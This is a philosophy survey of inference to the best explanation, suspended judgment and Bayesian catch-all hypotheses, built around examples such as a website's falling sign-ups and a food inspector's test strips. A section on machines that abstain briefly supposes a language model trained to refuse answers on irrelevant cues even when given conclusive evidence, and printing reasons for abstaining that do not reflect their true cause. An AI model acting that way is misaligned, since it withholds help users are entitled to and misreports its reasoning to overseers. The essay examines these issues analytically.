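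On this account, if someone hasn't looked for rival explanations, not knowing of a better one is no evidence that none exists, because they would know of none either way. If they had searched with an even chance of finding a better explanation that existed, and found none, the odds that there is one would halve.

A quick explanation can still be justified. Dellsén thinks the burglary case requires no search for alternatives, because everyone knows enough about locks, furniture and thieves to see from the start that nothing else would explain the scene as well. Strong direct evidence can also be enough in science. Several philosophers think that Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in liquid nearly proved that atoms exist. A reasoner without such evidence or background knowledge has to search.

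It is less clear whether failed searches for a rival are enough without direct evidence. The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that they give physicists a strong reason to accept string theory, which is extremely hard to test but has no plausible rival despite many attempts to find one. Davey finds it hard to imagine that anyone is justified in believing string theory on these grounds. His caution seems right. Any theory that unites all of physics is hard to think of, which would also explain the lack of rivals.

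Consolidation doesn't help when several known candidates are all plausible. The best explanation of the origin of life may be that it began with self-copying molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Three other serious proposals begin with different molecules, but all four molecules are nucleic acids. Dellsén recommends inferring only what the leading candidates have in common, in this case that life began with a nucleic acid. An owner who can't tell whether the cause is a faulty form or a failing server could likewise conclude that visitors tried to sign up and couldn't.

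### Explanations within easy reach

Davey tries to state the inference so that bad lots cannot arise. He first widens the list to include every explanation "easily available" to you, meaning any you could get with a little effort, for instance by calming down, opening a textbook or asking the physicist standing next to you. You must be justified in believing that your hypothesis is the best of all these, not just of those that came to mind, and the angry roommate is not justified in believing this.

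A careful person can find the best explanation within reach and still not be entitled to believe it. Suppose you search a little-known forest for Bigfoot by day and night, in summer and winter, and with hidden cameras. You find nothing, and "there is no Bigfoot here" becomes the best explanation you have. But you keep discovering surprising things about the forest, and tomorrow you may find that some of its animals can flee faster than any you know of. So Davey also requires that you be justified in believing that your hypothesis would still be the best if inquiry freely continued. He thinks this is possible, and cites the philosopher Deborah Mayo on tests that rule out many rivals at once. For example, a detective who learns that the killer was under six feet tall can rule out everyone taller without examining them one by one.

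Davey's rule has the odd consequence that if an asteroid destroys the forest, it becomes easier to be justified in believing that Bigfoot was never there, because no further evidence can come from the forest. Davey accepts this for natural obstacles, but not for a dictator who bans research. By the same reasoning, if a disk failure wiped out the hosting company's log, the owner would more easily be justified in blaming her form, even though she had learned nothing new about it. Dellsén's account avoids this because, on his view, losing evidence does not consolidate a hypothesis.

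Davey also raises a difficulty for his own rule, which he leaves unresolved. Someone with enough evidence to think that a hypothesis will stay the best may already have enough to believe it directly, and then the inference to the best explanation is redundant.

### A working hypothesis

Dellsén's *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* develops a more modest view, on which the best available explanation is only the one to investigate next. For example, a detective finds a woman shot dead and no suicide note. The woman's brother reported the death. The detective considers three hypotheses: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired a killer. Suicide would leave the missing note unexplained, and hired killers are rare, so the best of the three explanations is that the brother shot her.

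This reasoning can show which hypothesis is the most probable of the three, but usually not how probable it is. In a comparison of two hypotheses by Bayes' rule, the overall probability of the evidence cancels out:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁)] / [P(H₂) × P(E | H₂)]

To find the probability of H₁ by itself, the detective would need P(E), which depends on every possible explanation, including those she hasn't thought of. But she can decide what to do next without P(E), such as checking the brother's sleeve for gunpowder before looking into his sister's mental health.

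A bad lot is a much smaller problem for this view. If all three hypotheses are false, the detective wastes some time, but starting with the most probable one was still the best she could do. Dellsén allows exceptions for hypotheses that are easier to test, like the owner's broken form on the first low Tuesday.

The view doesn't cover when the investigation may stop, so it can't replace the stronger views. It fits well with consolidation, because the wave theory was a working hypothesis for years before most physicists believed it. But a detective who looks only for evidence against the brother is not searching for rival explanations, so her failure to find any would mean very little.

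### The three low Tuesdays

At four o'clock on the third low Tuesday, the owner is waiting for the hosting company's log of failed submissions, which is due at six. She has not opened the report on where her visitors come from.

Harman's rule, applied to her list of three, lets her conclude now that the form is to blame. Lipton and Musgrave would probably agree, since a form that hangs is a good explanation for missing sign-ups, but they give her no way to check that it is good enough. Schupbach would accept the structure of her inference, though she would still need a reason to think that the real cause is on her list. Davey would tell her to wait, because she can open the visitor report with one click and the log could easily change her mind. On Dellsén's account, it is also too early for her to believe that the form is to blame, because she has not searched for other explanations. She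 can already adopt the broken form as a working hypothesis, though, and ask a developer to test it.

Suppose she finds in the report that a Tuesday newsletter, which used to bring her about ten sign-ups a week, dropped its link to her site three weeks ago. The log is empty, and the fault was in her phone. If she had decided at four, she might have paid someone to rebuild a working form.

Or suppose that the usual number of visitors reached the form, and that the log lists about ten failed submissions on each of the three Tuesdays and almost none on other days. Any rival explanation has to account for those failures too, and neither her developer nor the hosting company can think of one that does. Davey and Dellsén would both let her believe that the form was failing, even though she still doesn't know why it fails only on Tuesdays. Reaching that point took her two hours, compared with more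 than twenty years for the wave theory.

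## Suspending judgment as a response of its own

On the third low Tuesday, the website owner spends two hours looking for the cause of the drop in sign-ups, without a settled view of what it is. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek skeptic of the second century CE, thought this combination set skeptics, whose Greek name means searchers, apart from other philosophers. In a passage Friedman quotes, Sextus says that some philosophers, such as the Stoics, think they have found the truth, others declare that nobody can find it, and the skeptics "are still investigating".

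According to Vázquez, in *Suspension of Belief*, Sextus's skeptics took up philosophy to find out which appearances are true, because they expected this to bring them peace of mind. They ran into disputes instead, and suspended judgment. Scholars disagree about whether Sextus is describing a state that simply comes over a person who faces such a dispute, or means that suspension is the rational response to it.

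### An attitude toward a question

Someone who has never heard of the website hasn't suspended judgment on why its sign-ups fell. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that even considering a question and having no belief about the answer isn't enough to suspend judgment. Suppose two readers wonder whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury at a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The first realizes he has no evidence and suspends judgment. The second starts to work it out from what he knows about the family, but is interrupted and drops the question. Both have considered the question and neither believes an answer, but only the first has suspended judgment. His neutral stance is an attitude in its own right, as belief is.

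Suspended judgment seems to be an attitude toward a question. In English you can suspend judgment about whether it will rain, but not "that it will rain". Friedman points out that it is hard to say which statements a person has suspended judgment on when the question is why grass is green, or how a hacker got into a bank's computers, even if a yes-or-no question can perhaps be reduced to a statement and its denial.

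This matters for why-questions. The owner can suspend judgment on why sign-ups fell before she has thought of any causes. Later she may list three, give each only a 10% chance of being right, and so disbelieve all three, but she still hasn't made up her mind about why sign-ups fell. Anyone who thinks the true explanation is missing from the list is in this position.

Friedman argues separately for the two halves of her claim that suspending judgment and inquiring always go together. She takes inquiring to be a state of mind in which a person aims to answer a question, so it needn't involve any outward activity. To show that inquirers suspend judgment, she starts from remarks such as "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won", which sound terrible. A person can know something and wonder about it at the same time. For example, you may know that your keys are in your tennis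 bag, fail to recall it, and spend 20 minutes wondering where they are. But something has gone wrong in such a case. Her explanation is that wondering, like every form of inquiry, includes suspending judgment, which clashes with knowing.

She is more tentative about whether everyone who suspends judgment is inquiring. One reason to think so is that inquiring and suspending judgment can stop making sense at the same moment. Once you learn that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari, you should neither inquire into its color nor suspend judgment about it. The ordinary meaning of "suspend" also supports this, since officials suspend a match when they plan to resume it and otherwise cancel it.

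Cold cases are a difficulty for this view. A detective has followed every lead about how a thief escaped from a building, and she now expects never to find out. She seems right to suspend judgment, though her investigation is over. Friedman replies that the detective can properly stay curious, so she is still inquiring in the relevant sense. But McGrath points out that hoping to know an answer is weaker than aiming to know it. People can pursue only so many questions, and a person can drop a hopeless one while still meaning to judge the matter if new evidence turns up. This describes the detective better than saying she is still inquiring.

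### Rival accounts

Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, also objects that if Friedman's arguments show that inquiry includes suspending judgment, similar arguments would show that it includes curiosity. But inquiry doesn't require curiosity. A mildly depressed detective with thirty years in the job can investigate a bike theft honestly and well without being curious about who did it.

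On Masny's own tentative account, you suspend judgment on a statement when you neither believe nor disbelieve it, you believe that you do neither, and you intend to judge whether it is true. He includes the intention because of cases like Ada's. Ada says she has suspended judgment on whether her flight, due to leave in five minutes, will be delayed. The airport then announces an hour-long repair, and she still says she is suspending judgment. She is making a mistake, but knowing that she has no belief isn't enough to oblige her to form one. Plenty of people know they have no belief about the height of the world's tallest tree, and they needn't form one. But if Ada has really suspended judgment, she intends to judge, so she should use the evidence when it comes.

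Because suspending judgment involves this intention, Masny accepts that it is inappropriate to suspend judgment on a question you think impossible to answer, just as it is inappropriate to intend to jump across the English Channel. An owner who knows that something blocked her form, and that the only log is gone, would then be wrong to suspend judgment on what it was. This is awkward, because she shouldn't believe any particular answer either. The account also deals with one statement at a time, so it needs adjusting before it covers someone who disbelieves every cause on her list. She would have to believe that she has no answer to the question of why sign-ups fell, and intend to find one, which makes the question the object of her attitude again.

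McGrath calls the state of the owner who has lost her log agnosticism, which means having too much confidence in a statement to disbelieve it and too little to believe it. Suspending judgment, in his usage, means putting off a judgment because you aim to make it later or under certain conditions. An American with no interest in soccer can be agnostic about whether Manchester United or Chelsea has the better goalkeeper without putting off a judgment, even when a British friend presses him for an answer. Conversely, a juror whom the judge tells to suspend judgment until the end of the trial may do so without being agnostic, because she puts the defendant's guilt so firmly out of her mind that she has no degree of confidence in it.

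In *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, Flamini (2024) describes a kind of suspension that can coexist with belief. He takes the notion of acceptance from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. To accept a statement is to use it as a premise for deciding what to do or think in some context, whether or not you believe it. A defense lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent. To suspend acceptance is to deliberately leave the possible answers to a question out of your premises. In one example, a detective hates a politician and believes that he killed a man. She knows that her politics shouldn't guide the case, so she assumes neither his guilt nor his innocence, and she discovers that his wife did it.

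Flamini also proposes measuring how far someone has suspended judgment by counting the possible answers they have not ruled out. If you know only that Jupiter isn't the third planet from the sun, seven of the eight positions remain. The measure doesn't work for most why-questions, because we can't count causes that nobody has thought of.

These accounts may describe different things that people do. Wagner (2024) argues that there is more than one way to be neutral. On her view, suspending judgment means committing yourself to indecision, and you can do this as an agnostic, as a precaution or hypothetically. The owner could do several of these things at once. At four o'clock she might be 75% confident that the form is broken, put off judging until six, and avoid assuming that it is broken when she talks to the hosting company.

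### When suspension is justified

Simion's *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension* distinguishes withholding full belief from being completely neutral. You may withhold full belief whenever your evidence falls short of what belief requires, even if it leans one way, but you may be completely neutral, with a credence of 0.5, only if the evidence is evenly balanced. A rule that you should suspend judgment exactly when the evidence is balanced misses this distinction. If 75% isn't enough for belief, the owner may withhold belief that the broken form is the explanation, but she would be wrong to give it a credence of 0.5. With a why-question, even complete neutrality rarely means 0.5. If three causes have equal support and exactly one of them must be right, each gets a credence of one third.

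McGrath holds that balanced evidence is a reason to be agnostic but not, by itself, a reason to put off judging, because an American in his example has balanced evidence about goalkeepers but no reason to plan on returning to the question.

Friedman similarly holds that having too little evidence is a reason not to believe, but that a reason to suspend judgment must also be a reason to inquire. Reasons to inquire can be practical. The owner has reason to suspend judgment on why her own sign-ups fell, since she is losing customers. She knows even less about why a stranger's site lost visitors last March, but if she has no reason to look into it, she has no reason to suspend judgment on it. This is a slightly odd use of "suspend judgment", but it explains why anyone would do so rather than just have no view.

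Sometimes the evidence is so thin that even partial confidence seems out of place. McGrath imagines a student on the first day of a neuroscience course who opens the textbook to a question about which neurotransmitters play certain roles in depression. The student might feel silly having any confidence in any answer before reading the chapter.

The case for separating agnosticism from postponement is clearest when better evidence is on the way. The log due at six gives the owner a reason to put off judging, but no reason to lower her confidence that the form is broken. McGrath also describes the reverse situation, in which you hold the only record bearing on whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, and an official is about to destroy it. If the record makes the charge about 50% likely, you should be agnostic, but you would gain nothing by putting off your judgment because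 you will never be in a better position to make it.

Simion's rule for withholding belief doesn't take into account evidence that hasn't arrived. If the hanging form were enough to justify believing it was broken, the owner ought to believe so at four, whatever evidence was due at six. The rule seems too strict about when to make up one's mind, though it is a reasonable guide to how confident to be in the meantime.

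Philosophers also disagree about what makes something a reason to suspend judgment. On one theory, a reason for a response is a premise of good reasoning that leads to that response. For example, "the form hangs" is a reason to believe that the form is broken because someone can reason well from that premise to that belief. Critics object that the theory cannot account for reasons to suspend judgment. McHugh defends it in *Reasons to Suspend Judgment as Premises of Good Reasoning*, but his defense needs several assumptions about how suspension and reasoning work. If he is right, "the log arrives at six" may be a reason to suspend judgment in the same sense that "the form hangs" is a reason to believe.

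Doubt about your own competence can also justify waiting if the doubt is temporary. If it is midnight, or you have had two drinks, and you have until tomorrow evening to compare two complicated insurance plans, you could probably reach a sensible conclusion now, but you will judge better in the morning. McGrath thinks that a bias you know you will never overcome, by contrast, gives you a reason not to judge a question but hardly a reason to put that question on your research agenda. Friedman can't easily agree, because she ties reasons to suspend so closely to reasons to inquire. Flamini has less trouble with bias, since Jana can keep her prejudice without using it.

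### Suspending when the evidence is strong

Epistemologists have worried far more about believing too much than about believing too little. Simion thinks science denial has changed this by drawing attention to people who don't believe things they have plenty of evidence for. In one of her examples, Anna tells a sexist named George that Glasgow Central station is to the right. Nothing counts against what she says, but he remains undecided. He ought at least to be more confident that the station is to the right than that it isn't, even if he calls his indecision caution.

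Simion locates the mistake in the process that leaves George undecided. On this view, our ways of forming beliefs have the function of producing knowledge. When they work properly, they produce a belief if the evidence is sufficient and suspended judgment if it isn't. Suspended judgment is justified only when it comes from a process that works properly. A person can therefore have too little evidence for belief and still be unjustified in suspending judgment, for instance if they suspend it out of wishful thinking.

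Suppose the owner built the form herself and leaves the question open because she would hate to be at fault. At four o'clock, her indecision happens to fit her evidence. At six, the log lists ten failed submissions on each low Tuesday, and she still says it could be anything. Her reason for staying undecided was just as bad at four, but nobody could have told from her answer. McGrath describes a similar case in which a politician suspends judgment on climate change, perhaps unconsciously, to avoid pressure to act against donors' wishes.

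Simion argues that her view doesn't oblige people to believe everything within reach, because they can take in only so much at once. In her example, someone stands outside Grand Central Station and spends an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building while a man in a green hat walks out of the station in plain view. On her view, the person counting isn't in a position to know about the man and so has no duty to form a belief about him. It is less clear what this implies for the owner, who hasn't read her visitor report but could open it with one click.

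### Machines that abstain

In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) asks how closely a machine's abstaining resembles suspending judgment. She studies classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as benign and malignant tumors. An abstaining classifier can also decline to choose a class.

In outlier abstention, a classifier abstains because the input is unlike its training data. A dog classifier should abstain on a photo of a cat, and perhaps also on a dog in the snow if all its training photos were taken in summer. In ambiguity abstention, the input fits more than one class, as when a dog has the size of a retriever and the coat of a Labrador. Schuster connects these with different grounds for suspending judgment. Being an outlier is a direct reason to abstain, whereas an ambiguous photo gives some evidence for each of two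 breeds but not enough for either. Adding winter photos to the training data would help with the dog in the snow, while the ambiguous dog needs closer examination.

Schuster also distinguishes systems by how engineers build in the option to abstain. In an attached system, a separate rule decides when to abstain. It may screen out unfamiliar inputs before the classifier runs, or block the classifier's answer if its certainty is below a threshold. In a merged system, the classifier itself learns to abstain as one of its outputs. Developers can label some training examples "abstain", but this takes a lot of work, and people often can't tell which examples will be hard for the machine. Or they can leave the labels alone and change the penalties. For example, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.2 for abstaining, then abstaining is the better choice when the chance of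 error is above 20%.

She prefers merged systems, mainly because suspended judgment is a response to the original question, such as which breed a photo shows. A rule that blocks uncertain answers addresses a different question, whether the classifier's answer is certain enough. By then the classifier has already picked a breed, so it isn't undecided. A merged system also learns when to abstain, whereas a programmer usually writes an attached rule in advance. Among merged systems, those trained with penalties come closest to suspended judgment as she understands it, because training with labels instead makes "abstain" one more correct answer.

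Schuster adds that merged systems allow better explanations of why they abstained. Researchers can often learn little more from an attached system than that its certainty was too low, but with a merged system they can trace the abstention to features of the input. She describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues scrambled the labels on 10% of their training images and put a smudge on each of those images. They labeled no images "abstain", but the classifier learned to abstain on smudged ones, and a heat map of the areas that most influenced this output highlighted the smudge.

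### From classifiers to text

Schuster sets aside systems that generate text. A language model looks like a merged system, because "I don't know" comes from the same network as all its other answers. Developers can train it to abstain by giving it sample replies, which resembles labeling, or by using rewards, which resembles changing the penalties. They can also attach a second program that checks each answer before the user sees it.

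Her preference for merged systems is harder to defend, at least for explanations. The owner picks the broken form as her leading candidate and then asks whether it is good enough to believe. That is sensible, and having a favorite doesn't mean she has made up her mind. A system that drafts an explanation and then checks it against the evidence follows the same steps. The checker can be a trained model that reads the question and the evidence, in which case it too learns when to abstain.

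A system that learns to abstain may also learn to do so in response to irrelevant cues. In the training set with the smudges, a smudge was a reliable sign of a scrambled label. The classifier would probably still abstain on a new photo with a smudge, even if the photo was otherwise clear and the smudge meant nothing. Rewards might similarly teach a language model to print "I don't know" whenever a question mentions stock prices, even if the user has supplied conclusive evidence. This would closely resemble George's mistake. A language model can also print a reason for abstaining, but that reason is more generated text and may not describe what produced the abstention.

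The philosophical accounts suggest what to look for besides the words a system prints. For Friedman, a classifier that outputs "abstain" and moves on to the next photo has not suspended judgment, because it keeps no question open. A system that prints "I don't know", fetches the log and revises its answer comes closer to suspending judgment. Flamini's account is easier to apply. If a system prints that the cause is unknown and then starts rewriting the form, it is using one of the answers as a premise, though it could test the form without doing so. Following Simion, one could give the same system the owner's question with and without the log, to see whether it abstains only when the evidence is missing. Masny's conditions are the hardest to check, because they require a belief about one's own beliefs, and it is unclear what would show that a machine has one.

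A system should sometimes abstain from explaining something even when the case is neither an outlier nor ambiguous. Suppose again that the newsletter dropped its link to the owner's site. The fall in sign-ups looks like earlier falls, so it isn't an outlier, and a broken form seems much more likely than the other causes on her list, so the case isn't ambiguous. But the form works. Nothing in the owner's daily totals shows that the true cause is missing from her list, so she needs some estimate of how likely that is to know whether to abstain.

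## Giving a probability to explanations nobody has thought of

The owner can try to estimate the probability that the true cause is missing from her list. This probability is her credence in the catch-all hypothesis. It is unclear what she should base the estimate on, and some philosophers think nobody should give one.

### Bayes' rule with a catch-all

Suppose a reasoner has listed hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, no two of which can be true together, and adds a catch-all C, which is true if all of them are false. After the evidence E, Bayes' rule gives each listed hypothesis this probability:

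P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ) + P(C) × P(E | C)]

The denominator is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, written out in full. Its last term depends on the catch-all's prior probability and on how likely the evidence is if the catch-all is true. The formula for every hypothesis on the list has the same denominator, so a reasoner who can't supply those two numbers can't calculate the probability of any hypothesis given the evidence.

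The statistician George Barnard raised this difficulty in a discussion published in 1962 and excerpted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). The statistician L. J. Savage had pointed out that the probabilities of hypotheses, unlike their likelihoods, add up to one. Barnard replied that they do so only if the hypotheses include every one that might explain the data, and that nobody can ever list them all.

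The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn have an example that shows how much can depend on the missing term. A food inspector visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes and tests each one for Salmonella with a paper strip. She assumes that the strips never make a mistake. In a careful kitchen 1% of dishes are infected, and in a careless one 20% are. All five strips come out positive. If she thought the two kinds of kitchen equally probable beforehand, the calculation is:

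Careful: 0.5 × 0.01⁵ = 0.00000000005

Careless: 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.00016

The kitchen is now 3.2 million times as likely to be careless as careful. Since no other hypothesis has any probability, the inspector should be almost certain that it is careless. Yet even a careless kitchen would produce five positives out of five only about once in 3,000 visits.

Now suppose she had kept back 1% for "something else", leaving 49.5% for each kind of kitchen. Her conclusion then depends almost entirely on how likely five positives would be if something else were going on:

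| Probability of five positives if it is something else | Careless kitchen | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 86% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

She has no good way to choose a row, because "something else" covers too many different explanations. A vandal in the kitchen would make five positives likely, whereas a fault that made every strip read negative would make them impossible. P(E | C) is an average over all these explanations, weighted by their probabilities, and she hasn't thought of most of them.

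Then she does think of one. The strips may be contaminated, in which case they would come out positive whatever was in the food. This hypothesis makes five positives certain, so if she gives it the 1%, the last row of the table applies and its probability rises to about 98%. Even if she had given it a prior of only one in 6,000, it would now be about as probable as a careless kitchen.

### Comparing only the theories on the list

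The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony recommended in 1970 that scientists include a catch-all hypothesis to keep an open mind, but he suggested giving it no numerical prior. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) quotes him as saying that each investigation marks out a "local" universe, and that the rules of probability apply within it.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon reached a similar view in two 1990 papers, *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* and *The Appraisal of Theories*. He called the likelihood of the evidence on the catch-all "utterly intractable", because working it out would require us to "predict the future course of the history of science". He proposed comparing only the theories that people have put forward. When the inspector divides the probability of a careless kitchen by that of a careful one, the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels, as it did for the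 detective who suspected the dead woman's brother. The ratio is 3.2 million whether "something else" has a probability of 1% or 99%.

That answer doesn't tell her whether to close the restaurant. If the strips are contaminated, her tests show nothing about the kitchen, but the ratio is still 3.2 million. Rowbottom makes this objection to Salmon in general terms in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*. He argues that beating the known rivals has no obvious connection with being close to the truth, unless there are grounds for thinking that no serious rival is missing. His objection doesn't depend on Stanford's induction from the failures of past scientists. He thinks those who believe our best theories owe an explanation of why they are confident that the probabilities wouldn't change drastically if every alternative were known.

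Even the comparison between listed theories is less certain than it looks, because people may not have worked out what those theories predict. British scientists in the eighteenth century saw little point in studying the tides further because Isaac Newton's theory of gravity accounted for so much about them. But nobody had yet thought of all the relevant factors, such as Kelvin waves, which travel along coastlines and which physicists discovered much later. Until then, any estimate of how well Newton's theory fitted the tides was partly a guess.

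A new idea can also change what the evidence is. Rowbottom imagines archaeologists in 1850 who find what they take to be pictures of ducks all over the temples of an ancient people in Spain and Portugal. They conclude that ducks were sacred, though they are surprised to find so few duck bones. No one alive in this story has seen a rabbit, because a virus wiped them out in ancient times. Then a preserved rabbit turns up, and an archaeologist realizes that the pictures could all be of rabbits. The inspector has to revise her evidence in much the same way. She wrote down that five dishes were infected, but once she suspects the strips, she can say only that five dishes tested positive.

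### Taking a new theory out of the catch-all

Bayes' rule doesn't include a way to add a hypothesis to the inspector's list. If the listed hypotheses share all the probability, anything else has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. In 1992 the philosopher John Earman described an obvious remedy, which he called "shaving off". The new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example. When doctors discover a new disease, "this disease caused the symptoms" becomes a separate hypothesis instead of an unnoticed part of the catch-all.

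Wenmackers and Romeijn turned this into a set of rules they call open-minded Bayesianism. De Heide (2021) describes its two main versions, vocal and silent, in *Bayesian learning*.

In the vocal version, the catch-all's prior is τ, an unspecified number between 0 and 1. The inspector multiplies each ordinary prior by 1 − τ to make room for it, so each kind of kitchen starts at 0.5 × (1 − τ). When she thinks of the strips, she splits τ into a prior for contaminated strips and a remainder. She then estimates how probable contaminated strips were before she tested anything, and applies Bayes' rule to the five results she already has. This is how she got 98%. Because the remainder still has no value, that figure assumes that one of the three hypotheses is true.

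In the silent version, she leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being on her list. When she thinks of the strips, she chooses their current probability directly and scales the others down in proportion so that the total is still 100%. If she chooses 98%, the probability of a careless kitchen falls from almost 100% to 2%, and that of a careful one from about 3 in 10 million to about 6 in a billion.

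Both versions preserve the ratios among the old hypotheses, so a careless kitchen stays 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. Some philosophers, including Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, reject this as a general rule, and it does seem too strict in some cases. If the website owner learned of several new ways forms can fail, she might reasonably raise the probability of a faulty form relative to that of a foreign holiday.

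The silent version is easier to use, but Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that it gives the reasoner too much freedom. The inspector could choose 98% or 5% for the strips without looking at her test results again. They therefore recommend a hybrid, in which she uses the silent version during ordinary work and the vocal version whenever her list changes.

Earman himself had two objections to shaving off. The first was that later theories get smaller and smaller priors. Suppose a scientist sets aside 5% for the catch-all and gives each new theory half of what is left. The first new theory gets 2.5%, but the tenth gets about one chance in 20,000. Strong evidence could still make it probable, as the strips show, but a theory isn't less plausible because somebody thought of it late. The second objection was that in a scientific revolution, a new theory can change what the possibilities are. Einstein's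 theory of relativity, for example, changed what physicists meant by time and distance, so it is hard to see it as part of the probability they had set aside for "some other theory". After a change like that, a scientist may have to reset all the probabilities.

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the first objection by never giving τ a value, so it can't run out. De Heide doubts that this makes sense. If τ has a definite value that the reasoner doesn't know, there is still a limit on how much of it can go to new theories. If τ has no definite value, it isn't clear what the reasoner is dividing.

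De Heide also found that open-minded reasoners can lose a main guarantee of Bayesian learning. Roughly, if the true hypothesis is on the list from the start, a standard Bayesian's forecasts will almost certainly approach the true probabilities. The guarantee can fail if false hypotheses keep arriving. Suppose a coin is fair, and "the coin is fair" is already on the list. Somebody keeps proposing new hypotheses, each predicting heads on the next toss, and the reasoner keeps giving the latest one a probability of 60%. The forecast for heads will keep jumping back to 60% or more, so it will never settle at 50%.

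Using the old evidence makes this worse, because it is easy to invent a hypothesis that fits results you have already seen. A fair coin has one chance in 1,024 of producing any particular series of ten tosses. A hypothesis tailored to the series gives that series a probability of 1, so a prior of about one in 1,000 is enough to make the hypothesis about as probable as the fair coin. De Heide's solution gives new hypotheses no credit for old evidence, by treating each one as if it had predicted the past results exactly as well as the reasoner did.

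This restores the guarantee, but it would leave the probability of contaminated strips at 1% after five positive tests, which is absurd. Inspectors know that equipment is sometimes dirty, so the inspector has a prior for contamination that doesn't depend on what happened in the restaurant. She can count her old results in its favor, and she can also test it by dipping a fresh strip in clean water. Someone who explains the same results by a curse on table five has no such prior, and should have to predict something new.

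### Is there anything wrong with the catch-all?

Philosophers call it awareness growth when a person comes to consider a possibility that had not occurred to them. In de Canson's example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If they learn about short stories, they will have a third possibility to consider, which is incompatible with the other two.

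Many philosophers think that orthodox Bayesianism can't handle this. By "orthodox" de Canson means, among other things, that credences obey the rules of probability over a fixed space of everything that could be true, and that people revise them by Bayes' rule. On this view the person with the book must already have some credence in "neither a novel nor poems", and critics say that nobody could have a principled one. De Canson reconstructs their argument as follows:

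1. Catch-all propositions are unintelligible, since the person can't say what they amount to.
2. If a proposition is unintelligible, there is no principled way to give it a probability.
3. A theory that needs such propositions should be rejected.

Steele and Stefánsson say that a person has no idea how to specify what a catch-all contains. In their view, people have credences only about the possibilities they are aware of, and the whole space of possibilities expands when someone thinks of a new one. They do consider a "subjective catch-all" for people who expect to think of something new. But it doesn't stand for everything else that could be true, and people who expect no surprises don't have one.

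De Canson mainly attacks the second step. Someone can know something about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Suppose the person knows that the friend who gave them the book loves experimental literature. They can be fairly confident that the book is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, without being able to say what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories were later rejected may have good reason to think that the true one is still unknown.

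She adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to understand or assess. If you have no training in physics and a physicist tells you that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, you understand them no better than "something else". Someone who has never discussed books with the friend may have no idea how to divide their confidence between novels and poems. If difficulty were a reason to leave a proposition out, Bayesians would have to leave out much of what they want to study.

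A reasoner has a credence in the catch-all whether or not they expect to learn something new. Anyone who has a credence in "it will rain" also has one in "it won't rain", and likewise anyone who has a credence in "novel or poems" has one in "neither". When the person with the book learns about short stories, "neither" divides into "short stories" and "something else still", while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were. De Canson describes this as learning to draw a finer distinction. Steele and Stefánsson call this way of modeling awareness growth "far more elegant" than their own, though they don't accept it.

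Her argument refutes the claim that nobody can ever have a reasonable credence in a catch-all, but it does less to solve Salmon's problem. In her examples, people judge how probable the catch-all is given everything they know, without calculating how likely a particular piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true. The website owner can make such a judgment by checking how often her past lists were incomplete. But if she then learns that most of the missing sign-ups were from Brazil, she can't use Bayes' rule to update her estimate, because, like the inspector, she can't say how likely that would be if the cause were something she hasn't thought of. She can only make a new overall estimate.

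### Evidence for and against missing explanations

A fact raises the probability of the catch-all if it is more likely on the catch-all than on the listed hypotheses taken together. This suggests looking first at how badly the listed hypotheses fit. A hypothesis fits badly when it leads you to expect something quite different from what you saw. Low probability alone is not enough, since any particular series of rolls from a fair die is improbable. The inspector saw five positive strips, but a careless kitchen would usually give her one (41% of the time) or none (33%), and five is the least likely number. When every listed hypothesis fits this badly, you have reason to ask what you have missed.

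A record of past surprises can also help. Suppose the owner has traced 20 earlier drops in sign-ups to their causes, and in four cases the cause was not on her initial list. She might start with a credence of about 20% in the catch-all. That is probably too low, because the record leaves out the drops she never explained, and those are the most likely to have had causes she didn't think of.

Samuel Ruhmkorff's *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* works out what follows if Stanford is right about the history of science. If there is probably an unknown theory at least as plausible as our best one, the catch-all should be at least as probable as our best theory. Suppose each has 30% and known rivals have the other 40%. Even if experiments rule out every known rival, and say nothing against the catch-all, our best theory can rise only to:

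P(best) / [P(best) + P(C)] = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5

So no amount of eliminating known rivals would make it more likely true than false.

Ruhmkorff doesn't accept Stanford's premise. He thinks the history shows at most that scientists are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, which doesn't mean that any exist now. It is also hard to know which present theories resemble the failed ones. Modern genetics is very different from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, so Darwin's oversight may reveal little about it. He sees more promise in comparing methods. The medical researcher John Ioannidis did this when he linked unreliable medical findings to features of the research such as small samples and a bias toward publishing positive results. The owner can similarly check whether the causes she has missed were mostly outside her own site.

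It is not even clear whether a new discovery should lower or raise the catch-all's probability. Shaving off always lowers it, since there is one fewer unknown theory. But as Ruhmkorff points out, Stanford's reasoning may imply that scientists should raise it, since they have just learned that their list was incomplete. The owner who finds out about the lost newsletter link has one more candidate explanation for this drop, but also a reason to trust her next list less.

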